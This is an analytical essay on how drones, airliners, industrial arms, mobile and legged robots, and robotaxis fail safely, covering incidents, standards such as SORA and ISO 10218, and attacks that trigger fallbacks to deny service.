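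On an approach, a fixed pitch and thrust soon become wrong, and the crew is already watching the instruments, but a handover leaves little height to recover from mistakes. On 6 July 2026, an air data failure on a British Airways A320 approaching Heathrow triggered a stall warning, and the crew flew in alternate law. BEA's preliminary notice, *Serious incident to an Airbus A320 operated by British Airways on 06/07/26*, reported a second warning at 3,000 feet, with a "possible aggressive recovery". Aero Corner's *An Air Data Failure Set Off Stall Warnings* reported that the aircraft landed without injuries or damage and that British investigators were examining the event.

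Showing a synthetic airspeed to the crew is easier to justify than letting the autopilot use it, because the crew can compare it with pitch and thrust before acting, whereas the autopilot acts at once. If designers do let the autopilot use it, they should limit how far and how fast the autopilot can change the flight path. Such limits would also have reduced the harm on Qantas 72.

On 21 May 2026, a Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over flight 447, overturning their 2023 acquittal. The court fined each company the maximum of €225,000. The presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the causal chain "within which the pilots' actions occurred", according to ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). Both companies had blamed pilot error, and Airbus said it would appeal.

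Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026) reports that the court faulted Airbus for underestimating the seriousness of the pitot failures and not informing airlines that used the probes. These findings concern how crews were warned and prepared, so they don't settle whether the computers should have kept flying. But they make it harder for a manufacturer to treat its responsibility as ending when the pilots take over. If a design's safety depends on what pilots do in the ten seconds after the autopilot disconnects, their training for those seconds is part of the fallback.

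## Contingency behaviour of uncrewed aircraft

A delivery drone's designers decide before take-off how it will react to each kind of failure, because it has no pilot on board and the person supervising it by radio may be kilometres away. On an airliner, two pilots on board take over when the autopilot disconnects.

### From holding position to ending the flight

The table lists the usual reactions from mildest to most severe.

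| Reaction | What must still work | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Position, control and energy to hover (or to circle, for an aircraft with wings) | Almost nobody at first, then whoever is below when the battery runs low |
| Change route | Position, control, and a map or traffic data | People and aircraft on the new route |
| Return home | Position, control and energy for the whole way back | People and aircraft along the way |
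| Divert to a nearer site | Position, control and an up-to-date list of sites | Anyone at a site that should have been empty |
| Land at once | Control and height, plus some measure of movement to prevent drifting | Whoever is below |
| Open a parachute | The parachute, its trigger and enough height | People downwind |
| End the flight | Only the device that stops the motors | Whoever is under the fall |

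The more severe reactions generally need less equipment, but they leave less choice about where the aircraft comes down. The table omits the radio link because the aircraft can start any of these reactions by itself. If a remote pilot has to order the reaction, the link must also work.

Flight termination, or ending a flight on purpose, usually means cutting the motors. A device separate from the autopilot should do this, because the autopilot may be what has failed. The aircraft then falls within a predictable distance, so it can't fly on towards an airport.

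A parachute softens a drone's impact but makes its landing point harder to predict. A 10-kilogram drone that falls 100 metres hits the ground with up to 9,800 joules of energy, while one that descends under a parachute at 5 m/s hits with 125 joules. But the parachute descent takes 20 seconds, during which an 8 m/s wind carries the drone 160 metres. A parachute also needs height to open, so it offers little protection during the last few metres of a delivery.

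### When the radio link fails

A drone and its ground station normally exchange messages at least once a second. When the messages stop arriving, the drone starts a timer and treats the link as lost only when the timer runs out. At 20 m/s, a drone covers 200 metres during a ten-second timeout. A shorter timeout reduces that distance but makes drones return home after more of the brief dropouts. Some autopilots therefore hold position for a few seconds before they do anything else.

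When a drone loses its control link, it follows a route that its operator stored in advance. On the simplest route, the drone climbs to a set height, flies straight back to the launch point and lands. The climb takes it above trees and buildings but may bring it closer to crewed aircraft. On a long flight, the straight line home may cross a hill or a school playground, so an operator may store a different lost-link route for each part of the trip.

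In controlled airspace, the crew tells air traffic controllers that it has lost the link and gives them the drone's route, height and expected landing time. In the United States, a large uncrewed aircraft can also switch its transponder to code 7400, which means "lost link". Controllers can't give the aircraft instructions, so they keep other traffic away from it. This works only if the aircraft does what the crew said it would, so keeping to a predictable route can be safer than taking a detour.

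The link can also fail in only one direction. If the drone still receives commands but its reports no longer reach the pilot, its timer never starts, and the pilot has to order the return without being able to monitor it.

When contact returns, the pilot should check the drone's position and remaining energy before sending it back to its route. Ancel, Moore and colleagues describe a real dropout during a NASA test flight in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*. The signal to the ground station weakened, and the autopilot began flying the aircraft to its landing point. The pilot interrupted the return after a few seconds, let the aircraft hover for about a minute until the signal recovered, and then resumed the flight. The pilot could intervene during the dropout because the hand controller used a separate radio link.

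### Several failures at once

The open-source autopilots PX4 and ArduPilot let operators choose a reaction to each failure. When several failures occur together, PX4 carries out the most severe chosen reaction. If that reaction depends on something that no longer works, PX4 switches to one that has fewer requirements. For example, it lands the aircraft instead of returning it when it has no usable position estimate.

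Ancel and colleagues used a similar ranking in their tests. The reactions in that ranking correspond to flight modes in ArduCopter, the version of ArduPilot for helicopters and multirotors.

| Failure | Limit in the tests | Reaction | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor satellite navigation | 6 satellites and 10 metres of position uncertainty | Land at once | 1 |
| Low battery | 200 seconds of flight left | Land at once | 1 |
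| Lost pilot radio link | Control signal below its minimum | Fly to an assigned landing point | 2 |
| Obstacle too close | 50 feet (15 metres) | Hover | 3 |

Suppose a drone with these rules is 1.5 kilometres from its landing point, flies at 12 m/s and needs 40 seconds to descend. It loses its link with 230 seconds of flight left. It is also receiving signals from only seven satellites, which triggers a warning but doesn't count as a failure. Flying back and descending would take 165 seconds, so the drone turns for home. Just over 30 seconds later, the remaining flight time falls below 200 seconds, which triggers the battery rule for an immediate landing. That rule takes priority over the return, so the drone lands where it is, although it could have reached its landing point with about a minute to spare.

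A better rule would compare the remaining flight time with the time needed to get back, plus a margin. With a margin of 30 seconds, the drone would have kept going. But if it then received signals from only five satellites, it could no longer reliably determine where home was, and the ranking would make it land immediately, even above a motorway.

The ranking of these failures does not depend on what is below the aircraft. With a stored map and inertial sensors, the drone could fly away from the motorway before landing. If its speed estimate is wrong by 1 m/s, it will be about 20 metres off course after 20 seconds, but it could still reach a large field.

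### Returning home on a false position

A drone flies home by reducing the difference between its estimated position and the stored position of its launch point. If the estimate is 300 metres too far east, the drone lands 300 metres west of the launch point, even though its estimated position matches the launch point.

A growing position error also makes hovering unsafe. Suppose the estimated position drifts east at 2 m/s while the drone is holding still. The autopilot corrects for this apparent movement by flying the drone west at 2 m/s. After a minute, the drone is 120 metres from where it should be.

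NASA's test software checked the autopilot's navigation status before passing it the chosen reaction. The software allowed a hover or a return only if the autopilot reported healthy navigation, but it always allowed an immediate landing. Because the check relies on the autopilot to flag a poor position, it doesn't work when the position is wrong but reception looks excellent, as it may if someone forges the satellite signals.

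Landing without a known position is also risky. A drone that keeps itself level but can't measure its movement drifts with the wind. If it descends 60 metres at 1.5 m/s in an 8 m/s wind, it may land up to 320 metres downwind. A downward-facing camera that tracks the ground can prevent most of this drift, provided the camera isn't the sensor in doubt. The NASA architecture that Hook and Skoog describe has a second switch that lets the safety monitors keep working in an emergency when the integrity of their data degrades.

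### NASA's tests of automatic reactions

Ancel and colleagues flew an eight-rotor drone at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia. In 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022, the onboard software only logged the reactions it would have triggered. In another 54 flights, up to October 2023, it could send commands to the autopilot. The test range had no buildings or crowds, so the team added virtual ones. The team also fed the software a constant high wind value, which raised the estimated risk of losing control.

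The software ordered the drone to hover when it came too close to a virtual building. Near virtual crowds, the software sent the drone to its assigned landing point or ordered it to land at once, depending on how much harm a crash would do. In the flights described in detail, the software followed the ranking when two hazards occurred together. The pilot took back control after each reaction, so the tests covered choosing and starting a manoeuvre but generally not completing it.

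One weakness of the rules is that they can make the drone land in a crowd, because they call for the most urgent landing where a crash would harm the most people. In one case, the drone was over a dense virtual crowd, in a narrow gap between two buildings, when the software ordered an immediate landing and the drone began to descend. A controlled descent is less dangerous than a crash, but the simulated wind was the only sign of trouble, and flying on for a few seconds to an emptier place would probably have been safer.

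On another flight, the software recommended an immediate landing because the battery really was low. The pilot flew back to the launch point instead and landed safely, much as the drone in the worked example could have done.

The tests showed that the software could rank hazards and command the autopilot in real time. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that testing with virtual hazards did not fully validate the system. They add that a complete version would need an independent, trusted controller in case the autopilot could no longer control the aircraft.

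NASA's Safe2Ditch software chooses a landing site for a drone after a failure. The operator stores a list of possible sites before the flight. The software estimates which of them the drone can still reach, then steers it towards one. On the approach, a camera looks for people or vehicles moving on the site, and the drone diverts to another if it finds any. NASA demonstrated this in flight tests. Because the system looks for movement, it can miss a person lying still. Each diversion also uses energy, so the drone can't reject sites indefinitely.

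### The Amazon MK30 crashes of 16 December 2024

A drone should stop its propellers once it has landed, because a person may walk up to it. But two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones stopped their propellers while still in the air at the company's test site in Pendleton, Oregon.

The first drone dropped a package at a mock house, climbed to 217 feet (66 metres) and cut power to its six propellers. Four minutes later, a second drone cut power to its propellers at 183 feet (56 metres) above a taxiway, according to DroneXL (2025). Without air resistance, a fall from those heights would take about three and a half seconds and end at roughly 35 m/s.

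Bloomberg reported from the NTSB's investigation that false lidar readings, made worse by rain, had led the drones' software to treat the aircraft as landed, as summarised in Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's record for one of the crashes, which gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update". The NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, so the software update is the better-supported explanation.

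An earlier model had squat switches, which the ground pushes in when the aircraft lands. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg article carried by Claims Journal, cites an unnamed source as saying that the model's navigation system confirmed a landing if two of three sensors agreed. Amazon left the switches off the MK30, and it is unclear why. The switches would have prevented the crashes if only one of the three sensors was wrong. If the update had corrupted the other two sensors, they would have outvoted the switches, just as two frozen sensors outvoted a working one on flight 888T.

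If the software mistakes a flying drone for a landed one, it stops the motors and the drone falls. The opposite error is less serious, as the propellers run for too long and the drone may tip over. The software should therefore require much stronger evidence to stop the motors than to keep them running. PX4, for example, checks for low thrust and little vertical movement before it treats an aircraft as landed, and a climbing drone meets neither condition.

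The NTSB describes another remotely controlled aircraft, flown from Manassas, Virginia, that combined squat switches with "jerk", the rate at which acceleration changes, to detect landing. Jerk rises sharply at touchdown, but it is less reliable than some other landing signals because a gust or strong vibration might have the same effect.

### Amazon's later accidents

Amazon paused its commercial drone deliveries in January 2025 and resumed them about two months later. During the pause, another MK30 crashed in Pendleton while staff were testing the Safe Contingent Land function. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the staff had placed a cart in the delivery area and flew a second drone above the MK30 as it hovered. The NTSB classed the accident as a collision with terrain or an object. A drone may need to move sideways before it can land safely if there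 is an obstacle below it and traffic overhead.

In October 2025, two Amazon drones flew into the same obstacle within minutes of each other. Amazon had also lost two drones in quick succession in December 2024. Automatically pausing launches after any unexplained crash, and having drones already in the air hold or land, might have saved some of these aircraft. These measures would usually delay only a few parcels.

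On 18 November 2025, a propeller on an Amazon MK30 delivery drone hit an overhead internet cable in Waco, Texas, as the drone climbed away from a delivery. The drone then made an emergency landing, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began an investigation, according to VCPost's *Amazon Delivery Drone Activates Safety Feature After Hitting Overhead Cable* (2025). If the drone had been designed to cut its motors as soon as a propeller hit something, it would have fallen beside the customer's house.

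### What regulators ask for

European authorities assess many riskier drone flights with SORA, a method developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators. The operator defines three zones, and the drone normally stays in the first. The second, the contingency volume, gives it room to hold, return or land after a problem. If it leaves that zone too, the operator must treat the situation as an emergency, and the drone should come down inside the third, the ground risk buffer.

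Containment is SORA's term for keeping the drone within these limits. The stricter form in version 2.0 requires the probability of leaving the first two zones to be below 1 in 10,000 per flight hour. It also requires that no single failure take a drone beyond the buffer, which matters more because a fleet that flies 5,000 hours a day could meet the probability limit and still have an exit every two days. Operators often meet this second requirement with a termination device that works independently of the autopilot. Version 2.5 grades containment as low, medium or high, depending partly on how many people are in the surrounding area.

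One simple rule is to make the buffer as wide as the drone's flying height. A drone that loses power at 100 metres while flying at 15 m/s falls for about 4.5 seconds and travels at most 68 metres horizontally in still air, so it lands inside a 100-metre buffer. With the parachute from the earlier example, it could drift 160 metres and land outside the buffer. NASA's containment monitor, Safeguard, continuously predicts where the drone would hit the ground if it lost all power, and triggers an immediate landing if its path would cross a boundary.

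EU law also requires several classes of small drone to have a reliable way to recover a lost link or end the flight while reducing the danger to others.

The United States has been preparing comparable rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's line of sight. Under the proposal of August 2025, drones would fly no higher than 400 feet (122 metres), and operators would need adequate radio coverage and procedures for lost communication, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. Restrictions would increase with population density, which is divided into five categories, and drones could not fly over large open-air gatherings. Operators would have to report unplanned landings, lost communication and malfunctions that take a drone into an unauthorised area. The UN texts for driverless vehicles do not include a similar requirement to report a stop in an unsafe place.

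The FAA proposal relies on industry standards for the aircraft, so those standards would largely determine how well a drone must contain its own failures. The proposal would also require some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones. Pilots may find it hard to give way if a drone loses its control link and turns for home without warning.

The law gives the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs began reviewing it on 10 July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, had said the final version would be very close to what was already public, as FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports.

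### Terminate the flight or try to land?

Flight termination keeps a drone away from other aircraft but endangers the people below. In a hypothetical example, a falling drone kills anyone within an area of 10 square metres. It would kill an average of 0.02 people over a town with 2,000 people outdoors per square kilometre, and 0.0001 over farmland with 10 people per square kilometre.

Suppose a successful controlled landing reduces these figures by 90%, but a failed attempt sends the drone into an airport's approach path, where it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing down an aircraft with 150 people on board. Each failed attempt then causes 0.15 deaths on average. Trying to land is better than termination over the town if the attempt fails less than about 12% of the time, but over the farmland only if it fails less than 0.06% of the time.

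Near an airport, the operator should end the flight at once if the drone is over fields, but try to land if it is over a town and still flying reasonably well. Far from other aircraft, an escape does much less harm, so a controlled landing is usually the better choice over both fields and towns.

The drone often has time to attempt a landing inside the contingency volume, and the termination device can still stop the motors if the drone reaches the edge. A successful landing protects people below, and if the landing fails, stopping the motors protects other aircraft. But if the device gets its position from the same receiver as the autopilot, one false position can prevent both from detecting that the drone has crossed the edge.

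A termination device can also cut the motors of a healthy drone. If it does so once in 100,000 flight hours, a fleet that flies 5,000 hours a day will drop a healthy drone every 20 days on average. For flights over a city, designers may want the device to require two independent signals before it stops the motors, although it is then more likely to leave them running when a drone really is escaping.

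## Stops and fallbacks in industrial, mobile and legged robots

A drone falls if its motors are cut. Most factory arms are easier to stop because brakes in the joints lock when the power goes off and keep the arm in place. But cutting the power can still cause problems if the arm is holding something or a mobile robot is in a fire escape route, and a humanoid without power falls over.

### Three ways to stop an arm

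The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* sets out for the company's own arms.

| Category | What the robot does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts the power at once, and the brakes stop the joints | The arm may leave its path |
| 1 | Slows down under control, then cuts the power | The drives and controller must work until the arm is still |
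| 2 | Slows down under control and keeps the power on | A later fault could move the arm again |

In a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may swing off its programmed path. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, the company's robots stop this way when they exceed a safety limit or when the safety-related part of the controller has a fault. A controller with such a fault can't be trusted to manage a gentler stop. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* warns that category 0 stops wear out the joint brakes, and that somebody has to restart the robot after a category 0 or 1 stop.

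If a camera detects an unfamiliar object while the drives are working normally, a category 2 stop is usually the best choice because the arm can resume as soon as the doubt is resolved.

Robot standards also distinguish stops by purpose. A protective stop normally triggers automatically, for example when a sensor detects somebody entering the robot's area, while an emergency stop normally needs a person to press a button. The emergency stop complements the automatic safeguards and must not replace them, according to ManualsLib's *Robot stopping functions*. Emergency stops generally have to be category 0 or 1, though according to a blog article also titled *Stop Categories*, a Canadian standard permits category 2.

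### What the 2025 standard changed

ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers the complete installation. The previous edition generally required performance level d for safety functions, on a scale from a to e where e is the most reliable. The new default is level d for a protective stop but only level c for an emergency stop, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*.

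A lower requirement for the emergency stop than for the protective stop is defensible because the emergency stop is a backup for when something else has already gone wrong. A protective stop may act dozens of times a day, and people rely on it when they walk up to the robot.

The new edition also requires a "normal stop", for use at the end of a shift, for example, which must not release the load unintentionally. One aim is to discourage workers from using the emergency stop as an off switch. The European Union listed the standard as harmonised on 7 September 2026, so manufacturers who follow it are presumed to meet the safety requirements it covers in the Machinery Directive. ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), the Slovak edition, matches the protective stop to the directive's "operational stop", in which the drives keep their power while the control system monitors the standstill.

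Both parts have clauses or annexes on restarting. In a fenced cell, a person who has stepped out of the sensor's view may still be standing behind the robot. A restart interlock keeps the robot still until somebody deliberately resets the interlock from a place with a clear view. The robot then moves only after a separate start command.

### Slowing down as a person approaches

A robot that stopped whenever anyone came near would get little done. Speed and separation monitoring lets it keep moving as long as it could stop before the person reached it. The rule comes from ISO/TS 15066, a specification of 2016, and ISO (2025) made the distance calculation a binding annex of Part 2. In simplified form, the required distance is

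$$S = v_h(t_r+t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + z.$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ the robot's speed, $t_r$ the reaction time, $t_s$ the stopping time, $d_s$ the distance the robot covers while stopping, and $z$ a margin for errors in the measured positions. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. The robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.4 seconds, and the margin is 0.2 metres. The person covers 0.8 metres in that time, and the robot covers 0.1 metres while reacting and 0.2 metres while stopping. With the margin, the required distance is 1.3 metres.

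A slower robot needs less room, so the formula also gives a speed limit for each distance. The table assumes that the robot always brakes at the same rate (2.5 m/s²) and has a top speed of 1 m/s.

| Distance to the person | Speed limit, 0.2 m margin | Speed limit, 0.5 m margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 1.3 m | 1 m/s | 0.72 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.72 m/s | 0.41 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.41 m/s | 0.05 m/s |

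If dust on a laser scanner makes its readings less accurate and the margin grows to 0.5 metres, the robot has to slow down earlier and almost stops when a person is 0.7 metres away. A delay in confirming readings slows the robot even more. With the smaller margin but an extra 0.2 seconds to confirm each reading, it may move at only 0.59 m/s when the person is 1.3 metres away.

When the person walks away, the robot can speed up again without a reset because the sensors have tracked the person the whole time. The calculation assumes a walking pace, so someone running at 3 m/s would need 2 metres of separation instead of 1.3. No separation distance is enough if the scanner fails to detect the person.

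Power and force limiting doesn't depend on detecting people before contact. The robot may touch them, but only below set limits on force and pressure. An arm whose scanner may be faulty could switch to this mode instead of stopping, provided engineers have already checked the whole task in that mode. The whole task matters because even a padded arm is dangerous if it holds a knife. That is presumably one reason the new standard drops the term "collaborative robot" and allows only the application to be validated as collaborative (ISO, 2025).

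### When the gripper is holding something

A vacuum gripper can lose its grip when the power fails. A 10-kilogram part that falls 1.5 metres lands with 147 joules of energy, enough to break a foot. A gripper held closed by springs keeps hold of the part, but it also keeps a caught hand trapped.

The arm can also trap someone. Suppose a hand caught against a table resists like a spring, with 50 newtons for each millimetre of compression. An arm that moves another 4 millimetres after touching the hand presses on it with 200 newtons, and locked brakes can maintain that force. Backing off slightly before stopping would be better, but this requires power and correct information about which direction is away from the hand. If the power is off, rescuers have to move the arm by hand, and ISO 10218 has clauses on movement without drive power. Releasing the brakes may cause a raised arm to drop.

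No single reaction suits both a robot holding a load and one in contact with a person's hand. Gill-Lakhowal argues in *Physical AI Safety* (2026) that automation teams must define approved exit states for robots that lose their authorisation to act. For an arm holding a pane of glass over a walkway, a sensible exit would be to put the glass down before stopping.

### Mobile robots that block the way out

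A fire alarm may make every mobile robot in a warehouse stop where it is. A robot 0.8 metres wide that stops in a 1.5-metre corridor leaves a 0.7-metre gap, too narrow for many wheelchairs, and locked wheels make a heavy robot hard to push aside. The robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan caused the same kind of obstruction on a larger scale.

The robots should instead drive to parking places outside the escape routes, stopping on the way only for people. At 0.5 m/s, a robot travels 20 metres in 40 seconds. If smoke has already blocked its scanner, it may only be able to creep to the nearest wall. It also needs a brake release that someone unfamiliar with the robot can find.

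Hard braking can tip a mobile robot over. A robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres high and 0.25 metres behind the front wheels tips forwards when it brakes harder than about 2.7 m/s². If its arm lifts a load and raises the centre of mass to 1.2 metres, the limit falls to 2 m/s². Part 1 of ISO 10218 does not cover hazards from the movement of a platform that carries an arm, so designers have to combine the standard's rules with those for the vehicle.

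### Robots that fall without power

If a humanoid 1.7 metres tall lost power while leaning 5 degrees and fell like a rigid pole, it would hit the floor after about 1.2 seconds, with its head moving at 7 m/s. A real robot would crumple at the joints, but a category 0 stop is still a poor choice when somebody is standing next to it.

Category 1 suits legged robots better, with the robot lowering itself to a stable position before the power goes off. A four-legged robot can fold its legs and rest on its belly, and a humanoid can kneel or sit. The arms should stop at once while the legs keep working, because the descent may take two seconds and a person may be caught in one of the robot's hands. Sitting down on a level floor requires working motors and a sense of balance but no camera, so the robot can still do it when the abnormal input is an image.

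None of this works once the robot has slipped too far to recover, or when the fault is in the leg controller itself. The robot will then fall, and it could hit anyone standing closer than its own height. A cautious designer would add that height to the required separation, increasing it from 1.3 metres to 3 metres in the example.

### Recognising a fall in time

Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, trained a small neural network to recognise when a humanoid can no longer avoid falling. Its only inputs are the joint positions, the joint speeds and the body's tilt and rotation. They simulated 81,920 walks with disturbances such as pushes, slips and delayed sensor data. The moment when a fall becomes inevitable was hard to label, so they labelled the first two-thirds of each sequence as safe and the last fraction of a second before impact as falling, and excluded the ambiguous part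 in between from training.

| Part labelled as falling | Stable moments wrongly flagged | Warning before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Last 0.1 s | 0.04% | 0.29 s |
| Last 0.2 s | 0.06% | 0.41 s |
| Last 0.4 s | 0.16% | 0.70 s |
| Entire last third, nothing left out | 4.1% | 1.22 s |

The network checks 50 times a second, so a false-alarm rate of 0.06% would mean 108 false alarms an hour if each check were independent and normal walking were as difficult as the simulated walks. Each false alarm would make a healthy robot throw itself to the ground. The real figure is probably far lower, because the simulated walks were unusually rough and errors tend to come in clusters. Push tests on a real robot produced no false alarms, but the tests were short. For a robot that works eight-hour shifts, the rate needs to be measured per hour.

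### Falling with less damage

After the alarm, a second network takes control of the fall. Meng and colleagues trained it in simulation with penalties for hard impacts, overloaded joints and excessive torque. An impact on the head or hands counted 1,000 times as much as one on the shins or shoulders. The robot, a Unitree G1, learned to pull in its legs so that its lower body landed first, and sometimes turned its waist 180 degrees, which no person could do.

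The table gives the average results of more than 5,000 simulated falls.

| Reaction | Peak contact force | Peak joint torque | Contact with head, hands or other protected parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to walk | 4,036 N | 613 N·m | 99% |
| Hold an upright pose | 3,132 N | 402 N·m | 82% |
| Damping: the joints only resist movement | 3,138 N | 304 N·m | 56% |
| Learned fall | 1,279 N | 132 N·m | 0.7% |

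The reported reductions of 68% in contact force and 78% in joint torque are relative to a robot that keeps trying to walk. Compared with damping, the best simple alternative, the learned fall still reduces contact force by 59%. On the real robot, the peak impulse was 286 newton-seconds, 22% lower than the 367 with damping. This reduction is useful but much smaller, and it is in impulse rather than contact force. The method works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, so not on stairs, where a fall does the most damage.

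*Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared several reactions to a fall for the same type of robot. Setting torque to zero, which lets the robot collapse passively, produced the highest accelerations and joint forces. Copying how people fall is also unsuitable. According to *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a person sacrifices an arm to save the head, but a robot's metal parts don't heal and any broken part can put it out of service.

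This work is designed to protect the robot. Meng and colleagues include no penalty for falling on people nearby, and their network has no camera input for detecting them. A fall that protects the robot's head may therefore land on someone. To steer its fall away from people, the robot would need to detect where they are, and it might suffer more damage as a result.

### A standard for balancing robots

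Existing standards don't fully cover industrial robots that balance. According to BSI, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and the one for service robots doesn't apply in factories. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, however many legs or wheels they have. This definition avoids having to decide what a humanoid is, which the industry can't agree on, according to a talk by Carole Franklin of the US trade association A3, reported in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*.

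By June 2026 the text had reached the committee draft stage, and publication was planned for about May 2028. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it does not apply to a humanoid falling on someone at home. ISO leaves the integration of these robots to a later second part. Companies that put humanoids into factories before 2028 have to decide for themselves what an emergency stop should do.

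### Learned policies that pause, retry or ask

Many robots now run on learned policies, such as the vision-language-action models described earlier. Their failures are often harmless, like a missed grasp, so unlike a car at speed, these robots can respond to an alarm by pausing to look again, retrying the step or asking a person.

An invented example shows how much the choice between retrying and calling a person matters. Suppose a policy completes 80% of its tasks. Its monitor catches 90% of failures in time, on both first and second attempts, and wrongly flags 5% of successful runs. Retrying fixes half of the failures caught, a person fixes 95%, and false alarms only cause delays.

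| Reaction to an alarm | Tasks completed | Requests per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 80% | 0 |
| Retry once | 89% | 0 |
| Retry once, then ask | 97% | 8 |
| Ask at once | 97% | 22 |

A robot that retries before asking for help makes nearly two-thirds fewer requests and completes almost as many tasks. For ten robots doing three-minute tasks, with each request taking a helper one minute, retrying first cuts the helper's work from 44 minutes an hour to 16. Retrying helps less if the cause of the failure persists, since a robot that can't see a transparent bag will probably miss it again. It doesn't help if the first attempt did something irreversible, such as knocking over a glass.

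False alarms are cheap here because a pause or a retry costs little, unlike the full stop and reset in the *RESCUE* calculation.

A robot can also ask a person before it acts. A robot told to put a cup away might give one shelf a probability of 55% and another 40%. In one method, the robot keeps every option above a threshold and asks if more than one remains, so it doesn't ask if it gives the wrong shelf 99%. Conformal prediction can set that threshold, though its guarantee is again weaker in unfamiliar situations.

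The robot also needs something safe to do while it waits. An arm with an empty gripper can hold still in a category 2 stop, but one holding a pan of hot oil should put it down before it asks. A humanoid depends on its balance controller while it stands, so it should sit if the answer may take minutes.

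## Fallbacks triggered on purpose to deny service

If a robot is designed to pause when its inputs are unclear, anyone who can make them unclear can stop it. Similarly, a person can hold up a driverless car by standing in front of it, and anyone who can trigger an airliner's climb warning can prompt the crew to climb. Computer security specialists call an attack that makes a service unavailable a denial-of-service attack. In these cases, the attacker causes the disruption by triggering the machine's own fallback.

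### Setting off the alarm instead of evading it

An attacker who only wants to stop a car has to give it something to detect, rather than hide an obstacle from it as an attacker seeking a collision would. A more sensitive detector makes the car easier to stop this way. The alarm may even be correct, since a person standing in front of a robotaxi is a real obstacle and the robotaxi shouldn't drive on.

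How much harm this does depends on how many vehicles stop, and where.

| Result | What the attacker needs | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| One stopped vehicle | A person or object close to it | Common on public roads |
| A blocked road | A stop in a narrow or busy place | Accidents, and crowds around single cars |
| A halted fleet | One trigger that many vehicles share, such as a server | Accidents only, on the public evidence |
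| A stop in a dangerous place | Control over where or when the vehicle reacts | Passengers trapped with an attacker; hard braking in tests |

On 1 March 2026, a single Waymo taxi stopped across a street in Austin temporarily blocked emergency crews on their way to a mass shooting, until a police officer moved it, according to Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026). Nothing suggests that anyone caused that stop on purpose, but an attacker could choose where and when to cause one.

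### Cones, crowds and a dead-end street

In July 2023, members of Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous group of anti-car activists, stopped Waymo and Cruise robotaxis in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* reports that they began before a state commission voted on whether to let both companies carry passengers at all hours. The commission approved this three to one.

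A reporter for Mission Local (2023) accompanied four of the activists on 8 July, when they reached three cars, the last at 10.40 pm. By KQED's figures, the two companies ran about 400 cars at night, so the protest that evening affected less than 1% of them. Neither company explained why a cone disables a car. Stopping is defensible, since a car with an unknown object on its bonnet may have hit something, but recovery is a weakness because the car can't remove the cone itself.

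People still use the same method. In Denver, one man has boxed in Waymo cars with his own car and traffic cones and thrown eggs at them at least 30 times since the service began there in September 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*. If each attack took one car out of service for three hours, 30 attacks would have removed 90 car-hours, which is less than one hour of work for Waymo's Denver fleet of over 100 cars.

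A forced stop can be much worse for passengers. One night in January 2026, a man punched the windows of a Waymo in the San Francisco Bay Area and threatened to kill the three people inside. The car did not move for six minutes because he was standing so close, according to Futurism's *Protesters Have Figured Out They Can Block Waymos and Berate Their Passengers*. Calls to the police and to Waymo brought little help. The car drove off only when a cheering crowd distracted him and he moved away.

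Crowds can also deny service without planning to. *Waymos stalled, confused in San Francisco* (Wang, 2025) describes people climbing on an empty Waymo at about 2 am while three Waymos stood still. Police had to clear the way.

In July 2025, Riley Walz and 49 others each ordered a Waymo to San Francisco's longest dead-end street at once. Nobody got in, and the cars left after about ten minutes. Walz said Waymo then suspended service within two blocks until the next morning, according to Vezess' *Poénnak gondolta, több tucat autóval okozott dugót* (2025). The company said its system automatically limits pick-ups in an overloaded area, which had prevented a worse jam. The limit worked, but it also left residents without robotaxis overnight.

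### Harmless objects that stop a planner

Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, searched for ordinary roadside objects that make a car stop when it should keep driving. Their tool, PlanFuzz, tested three planners from the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware. It placed objects such as cardboard boxes and parked bicycles in simulated scenes, varied their positions, and kept the variations that brought the planner closest to a wrong decision. Rules for each scene defined when a normal driver would keep going, so stopping for a box in the middle of the lane didn't count as a flaw.

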